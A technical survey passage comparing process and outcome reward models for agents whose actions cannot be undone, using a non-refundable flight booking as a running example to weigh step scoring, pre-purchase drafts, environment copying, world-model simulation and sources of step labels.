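# Process and outcome reward models for agents whose actions cannot be undone

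## Scoring an agent's steps and scoring its results

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the behaviour of another model. Developers use the scores to train the other model or to choose among its possible next actions. An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to a finished attempt at a task, or to its result. A process reward model (PRM) scores the individual steps of the attempt. Researchers developed both for mathematical reasoning, where a step is a line of a written solution, and have since applied them to agents, which are language models that act in an environment over several steps, for example by clicking and typing on websites. Unlike a line of algebra, an agent's step can change things outside the attempt, such as by spending money or deleting a file.

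### A flight in ten steps

Suppose a traveller tells an agent to book a particular flight on a non-refundable $340 fare. The agent opens the airline's site, enters the two airports, picks the date, runs the search, selects the flight, types in the passenger's name, declines the extras, enters the card number, opens the summary page and presses "Buy". Ten steps is ordinary for such a task. *WEB-SHEPHERD* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) collected human experts' demonstrations of web tasks, and the median length was about 5 steps for easy tasks, 9 for medium ones and 20 for hard ones.

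Kim and colleagues describe web navigation in terms from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The state sₜ is everything that matters to the task at step t, including the page in the browser, the seats left in the airline's database, and the credit left on the card. The agent sees only part of the state, through an observation oₜ, which is usually a text outline of the page, a screenshot, or both. An action aₜ is one browser command, such as a click on a given button. The policy is the model that proposes the actions, and a trajectory τ is the full sequence of observations and actions in one attempt, here (o₁, a₁, …, o₁₀, a₁₀). Step 10 is the commit step, at which the agent executes an action that it cannot undo without unacceptable loss.

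*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) defines the total reward of an attempt as the sum of the rewards of its steps: R(τ) = r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s₁₀, a₁₀). In the simplest version of the booking, every step earns 0 except the last, which earns 1 if the agent has bought the right ticket.

- ORM: f(τ) ≈ R(τ). The model reads the whole attempt and outputs one estimate of how well it went.
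- PRM: g(o₁, a₁, …, oₜ, aₜ). The model reads the attempt up to step t and outputs a score for that step, so the booking gets ten scores.
- Value: V(s) = E(R | s). This is the average reward if the policy carries on from state s.
- Q-value: Q(s, a) = E(R | s, a). This is the average reward if the agent takes action a in state s and the policy carries on from there.
- Advantage: A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). This is how much better or worse the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state.

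On the calendar page, suppose the policy clicks the right date two-thirds of the time. It then buys the right ticket in 80% of cases after a right click, and recovers in time to do so in 20% of cases after a wrong one. The Q-values of the right and wrong clicks are therefore 0.8 and 0.2. The value of the page is ⅔ × 0.8 + ⅓ × 0.2 = 0.6, so the advantages of the two clicks are +0.2 and −0.4.

The definition of a PRM does not specify which quantity the step score estimates. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) notes that some researchers use the correctness of the step and others use its Q-value. The paper itself uses the advantage, computed as the change in Q-value from one step to the next. In a written solution, that change equals A(s, a) because writing a line leads to exactly one next state. On a website, the change also depends on luck. If the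 last cheap seat sells while the agent is typing the passenger's name, the Q-value drops at that step although the agent did nothing wrong.

The 0-or-1 reward also ignores the loss from a wrong purchase. An agent that gives up at the summary page and one that buys a ticket for the wrong day both earn 0, but only the second costs the traveller $340. A scorer trained only on success and failure will rate the two endings equally. The designer has to include the loss in the reward, for instance by giving a wrong purchase −1.

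### Origins in mathematics

The DeepMind paper *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) made the first thorough comparison of the two approaches on a language task. It used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. A language model wrote 96 solutions to each test problem, and a reward model's scores determined which one to keep. The outcome reward model (ORM) learned from labels that record only whether the final answer is right. The process reward model (PRM) learned from step labels. Annotators marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions, which yielded 9,856 of these labels.

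When the outcome reward model (ORM) selected the final answers, 14.8% were wrong, compared with 14.1% for the process reward model (PRM) and 22.3% for a plain majority vote. Trace error, the share of right answers that contain at least one wrong step, was also similar at 4.4% for the ORM and 3.5% for the PRM, with wide margins on both. Step labels made little difference on this test. The comparison does not fully separate the effects of step and outcome labels, because the PRM started from the ORM's weights and so had already learned from outcome labels.

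About six months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI found a much larger difference in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), using a stronger model, the harder MATH dataset and far more human feedback. Their labellers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, producing PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Most of those solutions ended in a wrong answer but were rated highly by the PRM in use at the time.

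"Let's Verify Step by Step" compared a process reward model (PRM) with an outcome reward model (ORM) using best-of-N, which samples N complete solutions to a problem, keeps the one with the highest score, and checks its final answer. With N = 1,860, the PRM's choice was right on 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. The PRM beat the ORM at every N, and its lead grew with N, while the ORM did only slightly better than a majority vote. On 234 questions from recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, with N = 100, the PRM reached 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

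The two reward models had trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical ones, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. Step labels gave better results than outcome labels at every dataset size. They attribute this to credit assignment, which means working out which steps caused a success or a failure. A step label shows where a failed solution went wrong, which an ORM trained on outcome labels has to work out for itself. They attribute the near-tie on GSM8K to the quantity of labels, since in their own data a few step labels did about as well as many outcome labels. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) acknowledged that it was unknown whether any of these findings hold outside mathematics.

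The headline figure required 930,000 solutions, 1,860 for each of 500 problems, and the selection kept one per problem. The discarded solutions used only computing time, and a wrong solution did not make the problem harder for the next attempt. An agent that buys a ticket in every attempt spends money even on the attempts that are discarded, and a wrong purchase can make the next attempt harder. Kim and colleagues give this as their reason for building a PRM for web agents.

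### Labels, objects and timing

People often use "process" and "outcome" without distinguishing three things: where the training labels come from, what the reward model scores, and when the score is used.

Jia and colleagues write step data as (s₁, a₁, r₁, …, s₁₀, a₁₀, r₁₀), with a reward for each step, and outcome data as (s₁, a₁, …, s₁₀, a₁₀, R), with one total reward at the end. Both are adapted here to ten steps. They note that an ORM can be trained without outcome labels and a PRM without step labels.

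A model can score a finished trajectory, the state the agent has reached, or an action the agent has only proposed. In written reasoning, scoring a proposed line is equivalent to scoring the state after it, because the agent can append the line, look at the result, and delete it if it is bad. On a website, the agent finds out what the next state is by executing the action. A model that scores the page after each click can be useful for the first nine steps of a booking, but if the tenth click makes the purchase, the page it scores next is the confirmation. To stop a bad purchase, the model has to score the action before the agent executes it.

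Training uses scores to update the policy's weights, whereas a running agent has fixed weights and uses scores to select an attempt or action. Best-of-N can be applied to individual actions as well as whole trajectories. For actions, the policy proposes N options at one step, and the agent executes only the one with the highest score.

| Scorer | Training labels | What it scored | When |
|---|---|---|---|
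| ORM of Uesato and colleagues | Final answers | Finished solutions | Selection and training |
| PRM of Uesato and colleagues | Human step labels | Finished solutions; in training, candidate next lines | Selection and training |
| PRM of Lightman and colleagues | Human step labels | Finished solutions | Selection |
| PRM of Yuan and colleagues | Final answers | Finished solutions | Selection |
| PRM of Kim and colleagues | Expert actions paired with rejected ones | Proposed actions | While the agent runs |

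The best-known evidence for PRMs therefore comes from choosing among finished solutions, which an agent cannot do when each attempt involves an irreversible action such as a purchase. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that each step was correct into one score for a finished solution, and never used the PRM to choose the next line. Uesato and colleagues did try choosing line by line at test time, but in early experiments this raised the final-answer error by 1 to 2% compared with choosing among finished solutions. Irreversibility is a good reason to score actions before execution, but the mathematics results provide little evidence of how accurate those scores will be.

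### Step scores from outcome labels alone

A developer who has recorded a thousand bookings, and knows only which ones ended with the right ticket, can still train a model to score step 3. The simplest way is to train it to predict from the first three steps whether the booking will succeed. The best possible prediction is the success rate of bookings that begin with those steps, which is an estimate of the Q-value under the policy that made the recordings.

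The ORM of Uesato and colleagues made a prediction after every line of the solution. It was trained only on outcome labels, but its predictions agreed with human step labels more often (85% of the time) than with the outcome labels (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognise a bad step more easily than it can compute the answer. They warn that the effect may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

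Yuan and colleagues derive step scores from an outcome score. They define the outcome score of a response y as r(y) = β · log(p(y) / p₀(y)), where p is the model in training, p₀ is a fixed reference model and β is a constant. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per step. Training fits the sum to the outcome labels, and each term then serves as a step score. *AgentRM* (2025) applies the same method to agents, with 16 complete trajectories per training task.

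Yuan and colleagues also prove that the running total of these terms measures an average of the final score over possible continuations, weighted towards the good ones. This average is close to the plain average when β is large and close to the best case when β is small. Favouring the best case does little harm if someone can sample many continuations and keep one. But a booking agent gets only one continuation, so favouring the best case overstates how well a risky step is likely to turn out.

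Finding the step that went wrong is a harder test for such scores. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) retrained the method of Yuan and colleagues on 197,000 examples. The retrained model scored 41.5 out of 100 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. In their own method, a model writes out its reasoning, then a verdict on each step, then a verdict on the outcome, and is rewarded only when the outcome verdict is right. Trained on 3,200 solutions labelled by outcome, this model scored 85.2.

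The same method helped less on agent tasks, where it raised accuracy at finding the first error by 2.5 to 5.4 points across three base models. The best model reached 49.1%. Fan and colleagues point out that agents often fail because they left something out or explored fruitlessly, with no single bad step to find. Outcome labels can produce a step scorer, but for agents there is still only weak evidence that it correctly identifies the steps that caused a failure.

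### Degrees of irreversibility

An action is irreversible if the agent cannot afterwards restore the earlier state at an acceptable cost, so irreversibility is a matter of degree. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) defines an action as reversible within a budget k if the agent can undo each of its possible results for at most k. In the paper's example of an online shop, every action costs 1 except returning an item, which costs 10. Adding an item to the cart never costs more than 1 to undo. Getting back to a full cart after placing an order costs 3 before the item ships and 12 afterwards. The figure of 12 assumes that the item stays in stock while the agent tries to put it back in the cart. It may not, so no finite budget guarantees success.

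In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) place a "compensable" class between reversible and irreversible actions. Buying a ticket that the traveller can cancel for a fee is compensable. They call an action irreversible if no compensation exists or its cost is prohibitive. With the $340 fare, the only remedy is to buy another ticket at the current price, which few travellers would accept.

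Other people can also make an action irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state, the authority to write it back without anyone's help, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. Deleting a message does not meet the third condition if someone has read it. Restoring the old state can also do damage. When Waghmare and Sufi rolled a file back to a saved copy, they erased every later edit by another writer. Most of the 536 agent tools in their registry do not raise these problems, since 333 are listed as having no effect, while 115 are listed as irreversible. These are draft ratings, and a reviewer confirmed only about half of a sample.

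For web agents, *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) separates temporary state (the elements of the open page, the scroll position, the open tabs) from persistent state (data on the server, cookies, the browser's local storage). Choosing a date in the booking form changes the page, while pressing "Buy" changes the airline's database. *WebOperator* calls any action that alters persistent state "destructive", whereas *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (2024) uses the word only for irreversible changes to a website.

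The narrower usage is more relevant to purchases, because whether a change persists doesn't determine whether it can be undone. A shopping cart may be stored on a server and still take one click to empty. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor is temporary, yet Waghmare and Sufi could not recover it after closing the tab in any of three browsers. Pressing "Buy" has an effect that is both persistent and expensive to undo, and an agent that repeats the whole booking to get a better attempt pays again each time.

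## Choosing among attempts when every attempt has real effects

Kim and colleagues base their case for PRMs on the example of booking a non-refundable flight. An ORM can pick one of eight solutions to a mathematics problem, but an agent that makes eight attempts at booking the flight buys eight tickets. They conclude that the agent has to choose among possible actions during the attempt, and that an ORM "cannot be integrated" into methods that improve a web agent while it runs.

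*WebArbiter* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about forms, since an agent that submits a wrong form may have no way to recall it. The paper also objects that ORMs give sparse and late feedback, sometimes pass a failed attempt as a success, and cannot guide a search while the agent runs. The objection that bears on irreversible actions is that an ORM's score comes too late. Sparse feedback makes training harder whether or not actions can be undone, and a PRM can also mistake a failure for a success.

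It doesn't follow that the agent needs a score for every step, because most of a booking costs nothing to repeat.

### The cost of eight attempts

Suppose each of the ten steps in the booking is right with probability 0.887, regardless of the other steps. One wrong step ruins the booking, but the agent still reaches the end and buys a ticket. Suppose also that the attempts are independent, that one purchase does not affect the next, and that the judge of finished attempts never makes a mistake.

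| Strategy | Chance of getting the right ticket | Tickets bought | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.887¹⁰ = 30% | 1 | $340 |
| Eight full attempts | 1 − 0.7⁸ = 94% | 8 | $2,720 |
| Retrying until the judge reports success, up to eight times | 94% | 3.1 on average | About $1,070 on average |
| Choosing among actions, so that each step is right with probability 0.97 | 0.97¹⁰ = 74% | At most 1 | At most $340 |

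Making eight full attempts and then choosing one is best-of-N over trajectories, the method that worked well in mathematics. Here the judge's choice has almost no practical effect, because the traveller already owns all eight tickets, of which 2.4 are right on average, and the judge only picks which one to use.

When the agent retries, the judge's verdict determines when it stops. The agent makes a second attempt with probability 0.7, a third with probability 0.7², and so on up to eight attempts, so it makes 1 + 0.7 + … + 0.7⁷ ≈ 3.1 attempts on average. This uses an outcome judge while the agent runs, and Kim and colleagues cite earlier work by Pan and colleagues in which an agent retries after an evaluator reports failure. Retrying is reasonable when a failed attempt does little harm, but for this fare the agent buys an average of 2.2 useless tickets.

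Best-of-N over actions avoids the extra tickets because the agent goes through the booking only once. The figure of 0.97 per step is an assumption. If the policy proposes two independent actions at each step, both are right 79% of the time and exactly one is right 20% of the time, so a scorer would have to pick the right action in 91% of those mixed pairs to reach 0.97. Errors still accumulate over ten steps, and each step would have to be right 99.4% of the time to match the 94% of the eight full attempts.

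Assuming that attempts are independent overstates the benefit of repeating them. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent built on GPT-5 on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. Single runs succeeded 62.6% of the time. If runs were independent, four of them would include at least one success 98% of the time, but the measured figure was 74.7%, because the agent tends to fail the same tasks each time. In the extreme case, an agent that always succeeds on 30% of bookings and always fails on the others gains nothing from seven more attempts.

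Correlated errors also make choosing among actions less effective. A policy that misreads "next Friday" may propose the same wrong date every time, leaving the scorer no correct action to pick. Both the 94% and the 74% are therefore overestimates.

### Judging the basket before the purchase

Only the tenth step of the booking spends money, so the agent can carry out the first nine steps eight times, stopping at the summary page each time. An outcome judge then compares the eight summaries with the traveller's request, and the agent presses "Buy" on the best one. If a draft is right as often as a full attempt was, and the last click works, the agent has a 94% chance of buying the right ticket and buys at most one. This estimate is slightly low because a draft has only nine steps. At a success rate of 0.887 per step, a draft would be right 34% of the time, which would raise the chance of buying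 the right ticket to 96%.

A defender of the ticket argument could reply that this judge is a PRM applied at step 9, because the booking is not yet finished. Whether to call it a PRM or an ORM depends on where one says the attempt ends. Either way, the developer needs one score per draft and training labels that record whether the finished basket matched the request, but doesn't need a label for the click on the calendar at step 3.

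The judge should also be able to reject all eight drafts. Under the same assumptions, all eight are wrong 6% of the time, and if the judge can only rank them, the agent would then buy whichever wrong ticket ranked highest.

On a real website, eight drafts under one account may all write to the same basket, so the agent may have to keep separate sessions or rebuild the winning draft at the end. The fare can also change while the agent is still preparing the other drafts. Checking the summary page just before the purchase guards against both problems.

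A judge can also be useful when there is only one draft. Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, hold back every action that would change data and look for evidence against it. Their system, BlackSwan, works in three stages:

- The model states what the proposed action should accomplish.
- It lists specific ways in which the action could be wrong, and ties each one to a part of the proposed code, such as a recipient or an amount.
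- It checks each suspicion against what it has already observed or with new actions that only read data.

If the checks confirm any suspicion, the agent discards the action and drafts another. The model has to write down its suspicions before it starts checking, so that it cannot limit itself to the ones that are easy to dismiss. Oh and colleagues give the example of an agent splitting a dinner bill among those who attended. The agent may confirm the amount and the guest list but miss a message in which one guest cancelled.

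AppWorld is a benchmark in which agents handle a user's requests through simulated apps. BlackSwan completed 84.7% of the benchmark's 417 hardest tasks, compared with 58.4% for the same model without any check. The best competing method, which looks for evidence in favour of each action, reached 69.8%. On WebShop, a simulated online store, BlackSwan raised the agent's success rate by 12.7 percentage points compared with no verification.

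These gains required no trained reward model or step labels, and the checks applied only to actions that change something, which is good evidence that a developer can leave harmless steps unscored. Purchases call for more caution, for two reasons. First, AppWorld agents act by calling named functions, and it is easier to recognise a function that changes data than a button that does so on an unfamiliar website. Second, BlackSwan goes ahead with an action when its checks can neither confirm nor dismiss a suspicion. That rule keeps the agent from stalling but may be too permissive for buying a $340 ticket.

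### Copying the environment

If a developer can copy the whole environment, the agent can continue past the commit step and finish the task in several copies. The developer then keeps the copy with the best result. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues do this for computer-use agents, which operate a desktop by clicking, typing and running code. They call the method Behavior Judge (originally behavior best-of-N).

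For each action, a model compares the screen before and after and writes down what changed. These notes form a short narrative of the run. A second model compares the narratives of all the runs at once and chooses one run. The method therefore scores each run as a whole, even though it describes every step.

| Method on OSWorld | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One GPT-5 run | 62.6% |
| Choosing each action before executing it (GTA1, with GPT-5) | 63.4% |
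| Choosing among ten GPT-5 runs | 69.9% |
| Choosing among ten runs, five each from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.6% |

Humans score 72.4% on the benchmark. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suggest that choosing among actions may do worse because an agent that picks the best next action stays on its current plan, and may commit to a hard route when an easier one exists. The comparison with GTA1 does not prove this, because GTA1 is a different agent system with its own way of proposing actions.

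Mixing models makes it more likely that at least one attempt succeeds, because models fail on different tasks, but this helps only if the judge can identify the successful attempt. At least one of four GPT-5 runs succeeded on 74.7% of tasks, compared with 79.1% for two GPT-5 runs and two Opus runs. Using one run from each of four models raised this to 80.5%, but the judge then picked a successful run on only 68.4% of tasks, compared with 71.6% for the GPT-5 and Opus mixture.

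Comparing the runs with each other also worked better than scoring them separately. With ten runs from the smaller GPT-5 Mini, Behavior Judge reached 60.2%. An adapted version of WebJudge, which gives each run its own score from 1 to 5, reached 50.4%, barely above the 49.8% for a single run. An outcome judge for flight drafts should probably compare the baskets with each other too.

On the 159 tasks where the ten GPT-5 runs included both successes and failures, the judge chose a success 78.4% of the time according to the benchmark's scripts. The researchers checked the apparent mistakes by hand and found that many were valid solutions the scripts had rejected, which raised the figure to 92.8%. Some of the real mistakes came from missing small details on the screen, such as a minus sign.

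At those accuracies, the 94% for eight flight drafts falls to 74% or 87%. The lower figure is no better than the result of choosing among actions at 0.97 per step. These are rough illustrations because desktop tasks differ from flight bookings, but they show that drafts beat step scores only if the outcome judge is good. Computing costs matter less, since a GPT-5 run cost $0.72 on average, and ten runs plus the judging cost less than $10.

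Behavior Judge requires every run to start from the same state. A developer can arrange this by saving a virtual machine and duplicating it, but this does not duplicate the outside services the machine connects to. If an agent buys a plane ticket in ten virtual machines connected to the airline's real website, it buys ten tickets. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues acknowledge that runs can interfere with each other through email, cloud storage or shopping carts. They also left out eight of OSWorld's 369 tasks because these needed Google Drive credentials that their isolated environment did not have.

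Newer tools make copies faster and cover more kinds of state. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang, 2026) proposes "branch contexts" for Linux, which give each attempt its own view of the files and its own group of processes. When one attempt commits its changes, the system invalidates the others. Creating a branch of the file system took less than 350 microseconds, regardless of the original's size. *Planarian* (2026) can also save, restore and copy remote state, so undoing an attempt can reverse a database update as well as the creation of a file.

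Databases are harder to copy in large numbers. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) reports tests in which reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower in systems built for branching, depending on the number of branches and how many ran at once. In a search with 1,000 steps, one system completed 3% of the steps before it hit a limit on branches, and another completed 17% in two hours. Eight copies are a far smaller load. But all of these tools apply to systems the developer controls, so they suit a company's own files and databases better than purchases from someone else.

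### Simulating the consequences

When the agent can neither draft nor copy, it can try to predict what an action would do with a world model, which is a model that predicts the next state of an environment. In *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a general language model as the world model in a system called WebDreamer.

WebDreamer applies best-of-N to actions, scoring each one by its predicted effect on the page. At each step, GPT-4o proposes several actions, removes the irrelevant ones, and describes in words how the page would change after each remaining action. It scores each predicted result as 1 if the task would be complete, 0.5 if the agent would be on track, and 0 if the action would be wrong. The agent then executes the action with the highest average score.

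On VisualWebArena, a benchmark of self-hosted websites, WebDreamer raised the success rate from 17.6% to 23.6%, while a search that tries real clicks and resets the site reached 26.2%. On 100 tasks from Online-Mind2Web, which uses live websites, WebDreamer raised the success rate from 26% to 37%. Gu and colleagues could not run the search there because an agent cannot reset a live website.

The simulation itself seems to have helped. When GPT-4o scored the proposed actions directly, without imagining their results, most of the gain on a set of shopping tasks disappeared. The gains also shrank when the model simulated two or three steps ahead instead of one. It tended to imagine convenient next actions that the predicted page did not offer, so every option began to look promising.

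Later results vary with the underlying model. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt WebDreamer with Qwen3-VL-Plus and found no gain on VisualWebArena, where the agent succeeded on 22.7% of tasks with or without it. On Online-Mind2Web, the success rate rose from 12.7% to 14.7%. With GLM-4.5v, the success rate on the classified-ads part of VisualWebArena rose from 21.4% to 33.9%.

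WebDreamer always executes its highest-scoring action, even if every predicted outcome looks bad. Shen and colleagues' system, WAC, instead sends the rejected actions back with reasons and asks for new ones. This raised the success rate on VisualWebArena to 24.5%, a gain of about four tasks out of 233. After a fixed number of rounds, though, WAC also executes the best action it has, so a developer who wanted to use it for purchases would have to let it stop without acting.

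*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based world models, describes several later systems. Some accept or reject a single action, some rank several candidates, and others request a new proposal. According to the survey, the accuracy of the simulation limits them all.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured that accuracy in *From Word to World*. They trained two small language models on recorded interactions and counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the real next state exactly. Accuracy was about 99% in two text games with fixed rules, but 77 to 79% in the WebShop store. Exact matching is a strict test, since a wrong detail about an irrelevant product counts as an error, but plans also transferred less well from the simulated store. Agents that worked out their actions in simulation and then repeated them in the real WebShop succeeded 67 to 76% as often as agents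 that had worked there from the start.

Li and colleagues conclude that checking high-stakes actions in simulation can prevent irreversible failures. Their results support this more strongly for games with fixed rules than for shops.

In desktop software, the same click in the same state usually has the same result, but trial and error is still slow and risky. Guan, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Computer-Using World Model* that each action takes time, "undo" covers only some changes, and one mistake can damage a document. Their model predicts the next screen in Word, Excel or PowerPoint for each candidate action. To test its written predictions, they compared the action an agent chose after reading the prediction with the one it chose after seeing the real screen. The choices agreed 56% of the time with GPT-4.1-mini and 47% with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

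Even a perfect simulator may not help agents choose better actions. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz et al., 2026) tested agents on games, navigation and robot manipulation, and let them try actions first in an exact clone of the environment. Most of the models did worse on average when the clone was available, except for the GPT-5 family. Some models almost never used the clone, and others misinterpreted the results. This finding applies to agents that decide for themselves when to simulate. WebDreamer avoids part of the problem by simulating at every step.

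Simulating the purchase itself adds little. A language model can easily predict that "Buy" leads to a confirmation page, but the summary page already shows the date and price. Simulation is more useful when the page does not show the consequences, for example when a button emails everyone on a hidden list. The model then has to guess who is on the list, whereas an agent that can open the list, as in the method of Oh and colleagues, can find out.

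### When to score every step

An irreversible action should be scored before the commit step, but this doesn't require step labels or a score for every step. A single judgement of a finished draft can be enough, and a developer can train the judge on outcome labels alone. Kim and colleagues are right that an ORM cannot undo a purchase by scoring it afterwards, but they overlook the option of ending the attempt one click earlier, so that the ORM can score it before the purchase. Scoring each step is still better in three situations.

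One is a task that the agent can attempt only once, such as negotiating with a seller over chat, because it has no copy of the environment and cannot prepare several drafts. An outcome judge then has a single candidate, which it can reject but not improve. In the flight example, a perfect judge of a single draft would prevent every wrong purchase, but the traveller would get the right ticket only 30% of the time. Choosing among actions would raise that to 74%. The two methods can also be combined.

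A task can also have several commit steps. Suppose the traveller also wants a hotel and a train, and the agent has to pay for each before it can book the next. The agent can prepare eight drafts of each purchase, but if each purchase has a 94% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is 84%. The judge also has to estimate the Q-value of the flight purchase for the whole trip, because a ticket that matches the request is a bad purchase if every hotel is full that night. As the share of commit steps grows, scoring before each one gets closer to scoring every step.

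Drafts also lose their advantage when the early steps have real effects. A website may hold a seat for each draft, text the traveller a code each time, or lock the account after several logins. An agent that asks eight landlords whether a flat is free has sent eight messages before any judge compares the answers. If each flight draft cost $20 in fees, eight drafts would add $160 to a $340 ticket, while an agent that chose well at each step would pay the fee only once.

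## Building a model that scores proposed actions

Training a model to score actions before an agent executes them requires examples of actions labeled good or bad. An annotator can mark a line of mathematics wrong by reading it, but whether a click was good often depends on what the website does next, and finding that out can require making the click. Sources of these labels therefore differ in what they require of the environment.

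| Source of step labels | What the environment has to allow |
|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations with rejected alternatives | One run of each task by a person |
| Rollouts from intermediate states | Returning to the state after each step, many times |
| Recorded attempts with known outcomes | Complete attempts, without restarts partway |
| A trained policy's own probabilities | Nothing beyond the attempt the developer wants to score |

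### Demonstrations and rejected alternatives

Kim and colleagues trained their PRM on the WebPRM Collection, which they built from tasks on 50 websites. Annotators wrote the tasks, such as booking a reservation or changing a user profile, and performed them in a tool that recorded each page and action. Reviewers discarded 15% of the data, and the collection contains 851 tasks.

For each recorded step, several language models proposed an action on the same page. Proposals that differed from the expert's action became rejected actions, up to five per step. Nobody had to execute them, so the data can include a wrong click on "Buy" without causing a purchase.

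An action that differs from the expert's is not always wrong. For example, where the expert typed "Sony Camera" into a search box, a model might propose clicking on the box first. Kim and colleagues used fixed rules to remove such cases, but acknowledge that the rules miss some. They report 40,000 preference pairs, but their appendix lists 9,473 expert actions and 30,960 rejected ones, which makes about 31,000 pairs. The 40,000 figure seems to be the total number of actions.

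Demonstrations have two gaps that matter for purchases. Experts rarely reach a summary page with the wrong date on it, so the data contain few examples of what to do there. The labels also don't record the size of a mistake, so a pointless click and a wrong $340 purchase both count as "rejected".

### Rollouts from intermediate states

A developer can also label a step by letting the policy continue from it many times, with each continuation called a rollout. Math-Shepherd, an earlier method for mathematics, works this way. In *AgentPRM*, Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested a version that runs 16 rollouts from the state after each step and labels the step 1 if any rollout succeeds and 0 otherwise.

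In mathematics, a rollout only requires the policy to keep writing from the same line. On the airline's live site, running 16 rollouts from each of the first nine steps of one booking would mean buying 144 tickets for $48,960. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li et al., 2026) makes the same point about agents that send emails or delete files, because these agents cannot go back and try again. Rollouts can stop at the summary page instead, as the eight drafts did, but the agent then needs a way back to each intermediate page.

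Labelling a step as 1 if any rollout from it succeeds is a poor choice for irreversible actions, even with a perfect copy of the site. In the calendar example, the policy recovers from a wrong date 20% of the time, so at least one of 16 rollouts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁶ = 97%, and the wrong click almost always gets the same label as the right one. Using the share of rollouts that succeed as the label would give about 0.2 for the wrong click and 0.8 for the right one, which is far more useful to an agent with only one attempt.

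### Recorded attempts with known outcomes

Xi and colleagues avoid restarts by learning from complete attempts. Their model, AgentPRM, outputs one number M(s, a) for each action, and they train it to capture two quantities:

- Promise is the Q-value, Q(sₜ, aₜ).
- Progress is the change in the Q-value since the previous step, Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), which Yuan and colleagues also use as a step score.

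In the calendar example, these are 0.8 and +0.2 for the right click. Training minimises the errors in both, averaged over all steps:

L = ½(Mₜ − Q̂ₜ)² + β[(Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁) − (Q̂ₜ − Q̂ₜ₋₁)]²

Here Mₜ is the model's score for step t, Q̂ₜ is the target for that score, and β, which was 1 in the experiments, sets the weight of progress. At the last step, the target is the actual outcome. Earlier targets come from temporal-difference learning, which uses changes in the model's own later predictions:

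- δₜ = rₜ + γMₜ − Mₜ₋₁
- Q̂ₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Each δ measures how much one step changed the prediction. The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards, and λ controls how strongly later δs affect the target. Xi and colleagues set λ to 0.95, so events late in the attempt still affect the targets for early steps.

AgentPRM was trained on 16 attempts per task in three simulated environments, including the WebShop store. Its scores then guided a beam search, which keeps several partial attempts going and extends the best ones. With eight attempts kept and eight proposals for each, a small Qwen model succeeded on 76% of WebShop tasks. The success rate was 57% with an ORM and 54.5% with a step scorer that gave every step its attempt's final reward. Labels from rollouts led to 70.5% and required 1.9 times as much generated text. In BabyAI, a grid world, AgentPRM scored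 89.8 and the simpler step scorer 89.1, so the benefit varies a lot between tasks.

AgentPRM's labels don't require restarts, but its beam search requires a copy of the shop for each attempt it keeps. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about an agent that makes one attempt on a live site. Promise and progress rank such an agent's proposals on a page identically, because progress subtracts the same earlier value from each. Training on progress may make the scores more accurate, but it doesn't give the agent a second way to choose between proposals.

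#### Finding the weakest step

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, also train on outcomes alone, but they assume that a solution is wrong exactly when at least one of its steps is wrong. Their model estimates pₜ, the probability that the solution contains an error by step t. Training combines these estimates into one prediction for the whole solution and compares it with the outcome label:

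p = Σ wₜpₜ, where wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α)

The formula gives more weight to the steps that look worst. If three steps have estimates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the plain average is 0.4, while the formula gives 0.54 with α = 1 and 0.87 with α = 0.2. Using only the highest estimate would follow the assumption most closely, but when Jia, Fang and colleagues tried this, the model learned to judge only the complete solution and gave every earlier step the same score.

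The experiments cover only mathematics, where the method located errors better on average than the other outcome-trained methods tested. The assumption fits agents less well, because an agent can click the wrong date and then correct it. Jia, Fang and colleagues say their method can be adapted to reasoning that backtracks. Without adaptation, the assumption best suits mistakes that no later action can fix, such as buying the wrong non-refundable ticket.

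#### Labelling steps after the attempt

The method of Fan and colleagues, called TIPS, rewards a model for judging the outcome of a finished attempt correctly, and the model learns to judge the steps along the way. They give a lower bound on how much its written reasoning Z must reveal about the true step labels Y:

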